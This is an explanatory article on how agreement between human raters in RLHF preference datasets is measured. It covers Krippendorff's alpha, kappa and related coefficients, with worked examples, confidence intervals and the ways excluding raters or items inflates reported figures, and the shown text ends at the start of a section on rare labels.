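# Agreement Between Raters in Human Preference Data, and How Excluding Raters or Items Changes It

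## What agreement between raters can show about preference data

Human preference data record which of two AI responses to a prompt a person finds better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect tens of thousands of these choices and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people often disagree about which response is better, publishers of preference datasets commonly report how well their raters agreed, and offer a high figure as evidence that others can trust the data.

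### Collecting preferences and training on them

Developers ask raters to choose between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Another reason, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, is that people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer themselves. A rater may have grounds to prefer one of two wrong answers, so the chosen answer need not be correct.

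A rater is anyone who judges responses (other writers say annotator, labeler, coder or observer). A comparison is one prompt with its two responses, and a judgment is one rater's answer on one comparison. The form of that answer varies between projects. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes the simplest form. Sixteen raters read pairs of long research reports, with a suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and picked one report from each pair, with no ties allowed. At least three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided the combined label, the single answer that goes into the dataset.

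Other projects also ask for preference strength, meaning how much better the chosen response is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, gave raters five options, from one response being "much better" through "about the same" to the other being "much better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a scale from -3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better) in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a large public dataset from NVIDIA. The scale had no zero, and raters had a separate option for two invalid responses. Lambert notes that before training, developers often reduce such ratings to which response the rater preferred.

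Staffing differs even more. For InstructGPT, an early model of this type from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five raters on each comparison. Its published version holds 40,476 comparisons. Five raters make ten pairs, so at most about 2% of all possible pairs of raters can have judged any of those comparisons together. In a dataset like this, one cannot check most raters' answers directly against each other, because most pairs of raters have no comparisons in common.

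Developers then fit a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the response's score. Write r for the score, x for the prompt, y_w for the response the rater preferred and y_l for the other one. For each comparison, Ouyang and colleagues minimize

loss = -log σ( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first response. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If seven raters in ten prefer one response, the loss for that comparison is lowest at a difference of about 0.85. If the raters split evenly, it is lowest at zero. Disagreement between raters therefore brings the scores closer together. In the last step,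 the developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly, so it can pick up any habit the raters share.

### Reliability, and what it leaves out

Agreement is evidence of reliability in a fairly narrow sense. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) treats reproducibility as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. Data are reproducible if different observers, working from the same instructions on the same material, produce the same data within a tolerable margin of error. Preference data are reproducible if another team would get the same labels by giving different raters the same instructions and comparisons. Researchers don't have labels from those other raters, so they use agreement among their own raters as a substitute.

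Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes reproducibility from stability and accuracy. Stability is one rater's consistency over time. The memory study measured it by asking ten participants to repeat 75 judgments after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better", but these groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Such instability also limits agreement between raters. On a two-way choice, different raters from the same population will on average agree no more often than raters agree with their own earlier answers, because their judgments are just as unstable and their tastes may also differ.

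Accuracy is how closely the judgments match a trusted standard, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Most prompts that developers send to raters have no such standard, which is why developers hire raters.

Whether the judgments measure what the developer meant them to measure, which is their validity, is another separate matter. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers, a mercury one that repeats its readings to within 0.1°C and an infrared one that varies by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be more reliable if its scale had slipped by two degrees, even though every reading would then be wrong.

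Raters can err in the same way. If each of them picked the longer response without telling anyone, they would agree on every comparison. Any other group with the same habit would reproduce the data exactly, and a reward model fitted to those data would score responses by length. Real raters favor longer responses only mildly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones on average. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, human raters tended to favor the longer response when the gap in length was moderate and the shorter one when the gap was very large, but neither tendency was pronounced.

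Even a mild bias in preference data can cause problems after training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a recurring finding that rewards track length and make models wordy. When they penalized length during training, the model's answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

Tone also misleads raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people prefer more assertive outputs and that their overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors. Raters who share this preference for assertiveness will agree with each other in favoring an assertive answer that is wrong.

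Pursuing agreement can damage validity. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programs by violence. The researchers focused so hard on getting their raters to agree that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, warns more generally that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. For example, a developer who told raters to prefer whichever response has more headings would get high agreement.

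Agreement is still useful. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, because if raters are inconsistent then some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. With preferences, the raters may also simply have different tastes. Low agreement is therefore a reason to examine the data more closely, but high agreement does not rule out mistakes that the raters share.

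### When a sample speaks for a dataset

A developer usually measures agreement on some of the judgments and wants to generalize to all of them, including those that only one person made. Hayes and Krippendorff set conditions for doing so. Raters must work independently. The units they judge, here the comparisons, must also be independent of each other and should come at random, or nearly so, from the data in question. The raters should be common enough that a developer could find others like them.

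If two raters confer, the second judgment is partly a copy of the first, so a match between them is weak evidence about the instructions. Krippendorff lists subtler ways to inflate agreement, including recruiting raters from a circle of close acquaintances, training them thoroughly without documenting it, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. Preference projects often come close to these practices for good practical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues trained their raters at the start and answered questions in a shared chat room. This may well have improved the labels, but it also means that the 72.6% agreement they report among these raters depends partly on a chat room that another team would not have.

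Comparisons can also depend on each other. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C, so the 36 comparisons provide less evidence than 36 comparisons from separate prompts would. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

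If the comparisons that several people judge are chosen at random, their agreement rate can be used to estimate the rate for the whole collection. *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, checked its labels on 300 randomly drawn prompts, where human raters agreed with each other close to 80% of the time. The sampling error for an 80% rate on 300 random comparisons is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the rate for the whole collection should fall within that margin. A sample that favors easy comparisons does not support the same inference. In the memory study, an AI model screened 100 candidate pairs of responses per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences. This suited the study's purpose, but the 68.0% consistency rate applies to pairs that differ markedly and would probably be lower on ordinary pairs.

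The condition about raters exists because reproducibility depends on whether people outside the study would get the same results. Specialists can meet this condition. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, required relevant degrees for its science questions, and another team could hire people with the same degrees. The risk is that raters agree because of something they share that the instructions do not mention. James observes that homogeneous groups of experts may agree highly while amplifying common biases.

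To test whether reward models can predict the choices of new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on raters whose judgments were used in training, so most of what the models learned applied to other raters, at least within one screened workforce. The team also hired separate raters who had not taken the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so the screening test did not appear to increase agreement.

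### Percent agreement and chance

Figures such as 72.6% are percent agreement, the share of pairs of judgments on the same item that match. With two raters, this is the share of comparisons on which they gave the same answer. With three raters, each comparison has three pairs of judgments. A unanimous vote counts as 100%, and a two-to-one vote counts as 33% because only one of the three pairs matches.

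Percent agreement has no natural zero, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many options raters have and how often they choose each one. Two raters who flip a coin for each comparison would agree about 50% of the time. If they picked at random among three options, they would agree about a third of the time, so the same percentage means different things on different scales. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two raters who each put 95% of items in one of two categories. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. A score of 0% would require raters to disagree on every item, which Hayes and Krippendorff point out is unlikely unless they are working together.

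Chance correction rescales the figure so that zero has a meaning. Let A_o be the observed agreement and A_e the agreement that one would expect by chance. The coefficient is

(A_o - A_e) / (1 - A_e),

the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and it goes negative below that. If chance agreement on the InstructGPT comparisons was one half, 72.6% becomes 0.226 / 0.5, or about 0.45.

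Correcting for chance can reduce a very high agreement rate to a coefficient of 0. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI models use what they know about a person's preferences, two raters checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, because a rater who accepts every pair agrees with the other rater whenever the other accepts, and the coefficient was therefore 0. Their answers give no evidence that they could agree on which pairs to reject, though this does not show that they were careless.

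Agreement coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It suits preference data because it can be calculated when many raters each judge only a few comparisons.

### Which raters, which comparisons

So far the agreement figure has included all the judgments the raters gave, but in practice developers discard some before calculating it. Lambert describes buyers who receive preference data in weekly batches and expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The memory study dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments for reasons such as incomplete responses and failed attention checks.

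Other projects discard judgments because raters disagreed. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models with a small group of PhD students as raters, removed 15% of the samples because the raters could not reach a consensus, and reports an alpha of 0.701. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments on each comparison that were closest to each other, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. They report a weighted kappa (a two-rater coefficient that counts larger differences more heavily) of 0.890 and credit it partly to this filtering.

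Exclusion of this sort undermines the conditions above. The remaining comparisons are no longer a random sample of the ones people judged, and a judgment may remain only because it agrees with other judgments. An agreement figure for the remaining comparisons may be enough for someone who will train only on them, but not for someone who wants to know whether new raters would give the same answers on new prompts. Readers therefore need to establish which raters and comparisons a reported figure applies to after the exclusions before they can treat it as evidence.

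## How Krippendorff's alpha is computed for preference judgments

Krippendorff's alpha uses two quantities, observed and expected disagreement, which for a small dataset can be calculated by hand from simple counts. Observed disagreement is how often two judgments on the same comparison differ. Expected disagreement is how often two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ.

### From judgments to pairs

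Suppose three raters choose between response A and response B on six comparisons, and rater 3 skips two of them.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| Rater 2 | A | A | B | B | B | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | B | – | A | – |
| Number of judgments (m) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

There are 16 judgments, nine for A and seven for B. The next step in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) is to build a coincidence matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each possible answer. Each cell counts how often a pair of answers occurs on the same comparison. The matrix does not record which rater gave which answer.

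Every pair of judgments enters the matrix twice, once in each order, because neither rater comes first. A comparison with m judgments therefore has m(m - 1) ordered pairs. Comparison 2, with the answers A, A and B, has six: two A-A, two A-B and two B-A. Each pair gets a weight of 1/(m - 1), which is one half here, so comparison 2 adds 1 to each of those three cells.

| Comparison | Answers | A-A | A-B | B-A | B-B |
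|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B, B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | B, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | A, A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row holds the four cells of the coincidence matrix. The cells for A (6 and 3) sum to 9, the number of judgments for A, and those for B (3 and 4) sum to 7, the number for B.

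In a comparison with m judgments, each judgment is paired with m - 1 others, so weighting each pair by 1/(m - 1) makes each judgment count exactly once in total. Without the weight, a comparison with five judgments would count ten times as much as one with two, because five judgments make ten pairs and two make one. With the weight, it counts two and a half times as much, in proportion to the number of judgments.

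Percent agreement under this weighting is the share of the matrix total in matching cells, (6 + 4) / 16 = 62.5%. A plain count of pairs gives 64.3%, because nine of the 14 pairs match. The two figures are always equal when every comparison has the same number of judgments. Otherwise, anyone reporting percent agreement should specify which figure they used.

### Observed and expected disagreement

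Write n for the total number of judgments in the matrix, o_ck for the cell where answers c and k meet, n_c for the number of judgments that gave answer c, and δ²_ck for how much a mismatch between c and k counts. Krippendorff's definitions are

D_o = (1 / n) × Σ o_ck δ²_ck

D_e = (1 / (n(n - 1))) × Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck

α = 1 - D_o / D_e

where both sums run over all ordered pairs of answers. For a plain choice between A and B, δ² is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

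Observed disagreement, D_o, is then the share of the matrix total in the mismatched cells, (3 + 3) / 16 = 0.375. Expected disagreement, D_e, is the probability that two judgments drawn at random from the 16, without replacement, differ. The first is an A with probability 9/16, and the second is then a B with probability 7/15. Drawing B first and A second has the same probability, so D_e is 2 × 63 / 240 = 0.525. Alpha is 1 - D_o / D_e = 1 - 0.375 / 0.525 = 0.286.

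With only two possible answers the formula shortens to

α = 1 - (n - 1) × o_AB / (n_A × n_B) = 1 - 15 × 3 / 63 = 0.286.

The raters disagreed 71% as often as they would have if their judgments had been paired at random. Their agreement rate was 62.5%, but chance alone would have produced 47.5%, so they achieved only 29% of the possible improvement over chance.

Random pairing can match two judgments of the same comparison. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, exclude those pairs when calculating expected disagreement, and they give all pairs within items equal weight. On the six comparisons, this version gives 1 - (5/14) / (58/106) = 0.347 rather than 0.286. The gap shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With three judgments on each of 1,000 comparisons, fewer than one random pair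 in a thousand would come from the same comparison.

Pairs of judgments on the same comparison probably contribute to a known bias. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports that the customary estimate of alpha is too low on average, and that the bias grows with the number of raters. These pairs match more often than random ones, so including them lowers expected disagreement and therefore alpha, and more raters produce more such pairs. The bias hardly matters for a preference dataset with thousands of comparisons and a handful of judgments on each, but it might for a pilot study with 20 comparisons and ten raters.

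### Missing and single judgments

Rater 3 did not answer comparisons 4 and 6, so m = 2 for both. The calculation kept the other two raters' answers to those comparisons and did not require guessing rater 3's.

A comparison with only one judgment does not affect alpha. It has 1 × 0 = 0 pairs, so it adds nothing to the coincidence matrix or to expected disagreement, which is calculated from the matrix's totals. Krippendorff's example of missing data has 41 values from four observers on 12 units (his word for the items judged), but the calculation uses only 40 because one unit has a single value. Adding 10,000 comparisons with one judgment each to the six above would leave alpha at 0.286.

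In large preference datasets, most comparisons often have only one rater. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a study of how to train reward models on divided opinions, used four datasets. In one of them, most comparisons had a single rater, and the researchers could keep only the small subset with at least two. If a developer gets second ratings mainly for doubtful cases, alpha on such a subset will be lower than it would be if every comparison had a second rating.

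When each comparison has only one judgment, measuring agreement requires collecting more. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read responses before choosing between them, collected new judgments on preference pairs from an existing dataset with one rater per item. Alpha among the new raters was 0.25. They chose the same response as the original rater 59% of the time, but that doesn't measure how well the original raters agreed with each other.

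*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) had only one rater judge each pair of images, so it grouped the ratings by the model that had made the image and computed alpha within those groups as a proxy. It interpreted the positive values as good agreement between raters, but they don't establish this because no two ratings were of the same pair. If one model usually makes better images than another, its ratings will resemble each other and alpha will be above zero, whether or not two people would agree about a particular pair.

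Missing judgments have little effect on alpha if they are missing at random. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated ratings of 100 items by five or ten raters and deleted some completely at random. With half the ratings deleted, alpha was off by less than 1% on average, while Fleiss's kappa, a related coefficient that can use only items with a full set of ratings, was off by more than 20%. Real raters don't skip at random, though. If rater 3 skipped comparison 4 because it was a close call, the missing judgment was more likely than most to produce a disagreement, so alpha is probably too high.

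### Counting a near miss as less than a full disagreement

When raters also give preference strength, some mismatches are worse than others. One rater may call a response slightly better and another much better, or they may prefer opposite responses. The term δ² in the formulas sets how much each mismatch counts, and Krippendorff defines it differently for different kinds of scale.

- For nominal data, where answers are just names, δ² is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not.
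- For interval data, where the steps on the scale are equally large, it is the squared difference, (c - k)². Ratings of 2 and 3 give 1, and ratings of -3 and 3 give 36.
- For ordinal data, where answers have an order but no fixed spacing, it depends on how many judgments lie between the two answers. One adds up the judgments at c, at k and at every rank between them, subtracts half of those at c and half of those at k, and squares the result.

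Krippendorff applies all three to his four-observer data. Of the 40 usable values, nine are 1s, 13 are 2s, ten are 3s, five are 4s and three are 5s. The ordinal distance between 1 and 3 is 9 + 13 + 10 - (9 + 10)/2 = 22.5, or about 506 when squared.

| Difference function | δ² for 1 and 2 | δ² for 1 and 3 | δ² for 4 and 5 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | 121 | 506 | 16 | 0.815 |
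| Interval | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.849 |

Multiplying every number in a row by the same factor does not change alpha, because the factor cancels when D_o is divided by D_e. Alpha depends on how large the observed mismatches are relative to random ones. In these data, the squared difference averaged about 2.2 when two observers disagreed about a unit, and about 3.7 for mismatched values drawn at random. The observers' disagreements were mostly near misses, so alpha rises when near misses count for less.

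The effect can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five observers read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's chances from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha is 0.477 when the ratings are treated as names, 0.760 as ranks and 0.757 as equally spaced numbers. Most disagreements were by one point. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees 0.76 should know that observers often gave the same article different ratings.

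For a plain choice between A and B, all three functions give the same alpha because there is only one kind of mismatch, and its size cancels when observed disagreement is divided by expected disagreement. When a developer reports an interval alpha for preference strength and a nominal alpha for the direction of preference, the two values measure agreement on different things and are not interchangeable.

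The ordinal function is awkward because its distances depend on how often the observers used each value. In the table, the step from 1 to 2 counts for more than seven times as much as the step from 4 to 5, only because the observers used the low values more often. Removing some judgments therefore changes the distances between those that remain. Gwet, in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that such weights depend on the sample and have no straightforward interpretation, and he proposes fixed weights instead. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), which describes a program for computing the coefficient, lists the interval formula as the distance for ordinal data, using the squared difference between equally spaced ranks. An "ordinal alpha" for the four-observer data could therefore be 0.815 or 0.849, depending on the formula used.

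### What other coefficients take as chance

Published preference datasets report several coefficients besides alpha. The table sets out what each takes as chance.

| Coefficient | What happens by chance | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Both raters draw answers from one shared pool, with the shares that the two of them used overall | Two raters, named categories |
| Fleiss's kappa | The same, with a pool from all raters | Several raters, the same number of judgments on every item |
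| Cohen's kappa | Each rater draws from a separate pool, with the shares that this rater used | Two raters, named categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two judgments come from the shared pool, without replacement | Any number of raters, gaps allowed, any scale |
| Intraclass correlation (one-way) | Ratings of one item vary as much as ratings in general | Numerical ratings |

Alpha for named categories is nearly the same as Scott's pi. The only difference is that alpha draws the second judgment after removing the first, which makes expected disagreement larger by a factor of n / (n - 1). From this it follows that

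α = π + (1 - π) / n.

Krippendorff's smallest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into two categories and agree on six of them. Their 20 values give a Scott's pi of 0.048 and an alpha of 0.095. With 2,000 values, the two coefficients could differ by at most 0.001.

Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ when there are two raters, though writers often claim they are equal, and more data will not necessarily reduce the difference. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. They both choose the first response on 30 and both choose the second on 20. On the other 50, rater 1 chooses the first response and rater 2 the second, so they agree half the time. Rater 1 chose the first response 80 times and rater 2 only 30 times, so under Cohen's definition chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%, and kappa is (0.50 - 0.38) / 0.62 = 0.19. Alpha pools both raters' choices, 110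 for the first response and 90 for the second, so it is 1 - 199 × 50 / (110 × 90) = -0.005.

The raters agreed somewhat more than chance by kappa, but no more than chance by alpha. Kappa reflects that their answers are related, since rater 1 chose the first response whenever rater 2 did. Given how differently they used the two options, 50% was the highest agreement they could have reached. Alpha reflects that replacing rater 1 with rater 2 would produce quite different data. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability for this reason, since a systematic difference between raters can raise it. Artstein and Poesio are less strict, and think the choice depends on whether one means chance agreement between arbitrary raters or between the particular people who produced the data. A developer who wants to know what other raters would say is interested in arbitrary raters, which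 favors alpha. When two raters have the same rate of choosing each option, kappa equals pi, and alpha is close to both in a large dataset.

Joseph Fleiss confusingly named his 1971 coefficient for several raters kappa, although it generalizes Scott's pi, as Artstein and Poesio point out. A "Fleiss's kappa" in a dataset paper is therefore close to alpha, provided every item has the same number of judgments. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for example, has three judgments on each of 5,651 comparisons. Its raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs and had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.428. The formula above also gives an alpha of 0.428, because with 16,953 judgments the correction appears only in the fifth decimal place. The average of Cohen's kappa over pairs of raters was 0.412, but Artstein and Poesio advise against such averages where a coefficient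 for several raters is available.

The intraclass correlation looks like a different sort of statistic, but alpha grew out of the same idea. Treat each rating as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item and a random error. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

variance between items / (variance between items + error variance).

Artstein and Poesio estimate this as 1 minus the variance within items divided by the total variance. They then rewrite both variances using the fact that the sum of the squared deviations of N numbers from their mean equals the sum of the squared differences between all ordered pairs of them, divided by 2N. The formula then contains only differences between pairs of judgments, and it becomes alpha when the squared difference is allowed to be any other δ².

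This gives a second way to read the alpha of 0.286 from the six comparisons. With A coded as 0 and B as 1, the variance is 0.1875 within comparisons and 0.2625 overall, so about 29% of the variance in the raters' choices came from differences between comparisons. The rest came from differences between raters judging the same pair of responses.

One version of the intraclass correlation measures the reliability of a panel's average grade, whereas alpha describes a single annotator's grade. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI judges that also collected human grades from 0 to 4, reports an alpha of 0.571 and an intraclass correlation of this kind of 0.802 for the same annotators. The average is steadier because individual errors partly cancel, so 0.802 greatly overstates the agreement between two people.

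### How uncertain the figure is

Alpha computed from a sample of comparisons is an estimate that varies from sample to sample. No exact formula exists for how much it varies, so researchers estimate this with the bootstrap, which simulates repeated sampling by drawing many new samples from the existing data.

Hayes and Krippendorff use the newspaper ratings to show how to compute a confidence interval for alpha. Five observers rated 40 articles, but some ratings were missing, which left 159 judgments and 239 pairs. Their program drew 239 pairs at random from those available, computed alpha, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.708 to 0.808, which is the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.760.

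The same 10,000 values also give the probability that alpha for all such articles is below a required minimum. That probability was 1.25% for a minimum of 0.70 and 94.7% for a minimum of 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as the right test. Data can easily show better-than-chance agreement, which is what researchers often test for, and still be far too unreliable to use.

The interval is too narrow. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha*, describes a later version of the procedure, which builds each artificial dataset by drawing single pairs of judgments and keeps expected disagreement at its original value. This treats the pairs as independent evidence, even though pairs from the same article can share a judgment. An article with four judgments has six pairs, each judgment is in three of them, and if the article is ambiguous, several of the six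 will probably be mismatches. *Standard Error of Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2015), a blog post by the developer of a rival program, calls the method "terrible" and recommends drawing whole articles instead.

Simulations support the criticism. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. When Zapf and colleagues tested Krippendorff's procedure on samples of 100 items, its intervals typically contained the true value about 60% of the time. Hughes gives 74% as an example from his own simulations. Both found that drawing whole items worked well.

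For preference data, that method goes as follows:

1. From the N comparisons in the data, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each brings all its judgments with it.
2. Compute alpha for this new dataset.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

With the six comparisons above, one draw might be comparisons 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6. It has 15 judgments, 11 of them for A, and an alpha of 1 - 14 × 1 / 44 = 0.68. Another might be comparisons 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an alpha of 1 - 16 × 4 / 72 = 0.11. Six comparisons are too few to estimate alpha precisely. The estimate is not much more precise for Krippendorff's four-observer data, which have 11 usable units. Their nominal alpha is 0.743, and Hughes's interval for it runs from 0.46 to 1.

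Gwet calculates the variance with a formula instead of a bootstrap, but he also treats the articles as the sampled units. Treating the ratings as equally spaced, his interval for the newspaper data is 0.672 to 0.843, about 70% wider than Hayes and Krippendorff's. With Gwet's standard error of 0.042 and a normal approximation, the probability that the true alpha is below 0.70 rises from about 1% to about 9%. A project that requires an alpha of at least 0.70 might reasonably accept a 1% risk but hesitate at 9%.

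### The choice of raters

All of these intervals describe how alpha would vary if the same raters judged other comparisons from the same source. They account for variation in which comparisons were sampled and for inconsistency in the judgments, but not for variation in which raters the developer hired, which can matter more when there are few raters.

*Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) illustrates the problem using ratings from nine psychologists, who each sorted the same 40 images into five stages of physical development. Fleiss's kappa for all nine was 0.62. Gwet then recomputed it on the same images, leaving out one psychologist at a time. Kappa was 0.69 without rater 9 and 0.60 without rater 8. With two psychologists left out, it ranged from about 0.59 to 0.72.

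The jackknife turns figures like these into a standard error. It adds up the squared deviations of the nine leave-one-out values from their mean, multiplies the sum by 8/9 and takes the square root. Here the standard error from the choice of psychologists alone is about 0.07. For the newspaper data, Gwet adds a component of this kind to the variance from the choice of articles. This widens the interval from 0.672–0.843 to 0.627–0.887, and the risk that alpha is below 0.70 roughly doubles again, to about 19%.

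Collecting more comparisons does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. In the study of research reports, 5,651 comparisons give a narrow bootstrap interval for Fleiss's kappa, 0.412 to 0.444, but the judgments came from 16 experts. If the bootstrap resampled comparisons, as is usual, the interval reflects only how kappa would vary if the same 16 experts judged other reports. The kappa for a different 16 experts could well fall outside it.

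Gwet's 2008 formulas require every rater to judge every item, which seldom happens in preference projects. Recomputing alpha without each rater in turn works even when judgments are missing, and it takes very little computation. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator was left out, so no single annotator was responsible for the overall figure of 0.571. The six-comparison example would fail this check, since alpha more than doubles without rater 3. If a developer drops a rater for disagreeing, an ordinary bootstrap on the remaining judgments omits the uncertainty added by that decision because it does not repeat the decision in each resample.

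## How ties, scales and unbalanced labels change the figure

The same judgments can produce very different agreement figures before anyone excludes a rater or a comparison. The figure depends on how often raters use each label, what the developer does with ties, and how much ratings that are close but not identical count as agreement.

### Converting percent agreement on two-way choices

Many preference datasets come with percent agreement and nothing else, but for a choice between two responses it converts easily to alpha. If a program shows the responses in random order, raters pick the first about half the time, so two judgments drawn at random match about half the time. With p for percent agreement,

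α ≈ (p - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 2p - 1.

An agreement rate of 73% therefore corresponds to an alpha of about 0.46, and 63% to about 0.26. The approximation stays close when labels are somewhat unbalanced. If raters pick the first response 60% of the time, for example, 73% agreement gives an alpha of 0.44.

Randomizing the order of responses can raise alpha without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose one model wins 80% of the judgments and its responses always come first. Two judgments from different comparisons would then match 68% of the time by chance, so 73% agreement between raters gives an alpha of only 0.16. Shuffling the positions raises alpha to 0.46, because the raters' shared view that one model is better now counts as agreement beyond chance. The lower figure includes only their additional agreement about particular comparisons.

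For choices with more options, James describes a coefficient from 1954 called S, which treats all k options as equally likely:

S = 1 - k(1 - p) / (k - 1).

With two options, S equals 2p - 1, so it allows comparison between early and recent preference projects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the earliest project here, had raters choose the best of four short texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked raters to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies.

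| Source | Whose judgments | Options | Percent agreement | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | The authors | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| The same, on summaries | Authors and hired raters | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Hired raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
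| The 2026 study of research reports | Experts | 2 | 71.4% | 0.43 |

After correcting for chance, the 60% in the first row is slightly the highest of the authors' and hired raters' own figures, although it is the lowest before correction. In the last row, 2p - 1 reproduces that study's Fleiss's kappa of 0.428, which confirms the conversion.

Anthropic's 63% warrants more caution because it comes from about 320 examples, so sampling error alone puts S between roughly 0.15 and 0.37. The researchers also suspected that the sample was poor, because their reward model did worse on it too. The figure also compares two different groups of people. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, whereas the summarization team kept only raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with its researchers.

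These datasets are now old, but recent figures are no higher. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students rejudge 720 comparisons from the Anthropic data and found a weighted kappa of 0.40 for which response was better. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend.

### Rare labels and Gwet's AC1

The shortcut fails when one label is much more common than the other. Such imbalance is rare with shuffled pairs, but it is normal when raters check single responses for harm and most of the responses are safe.

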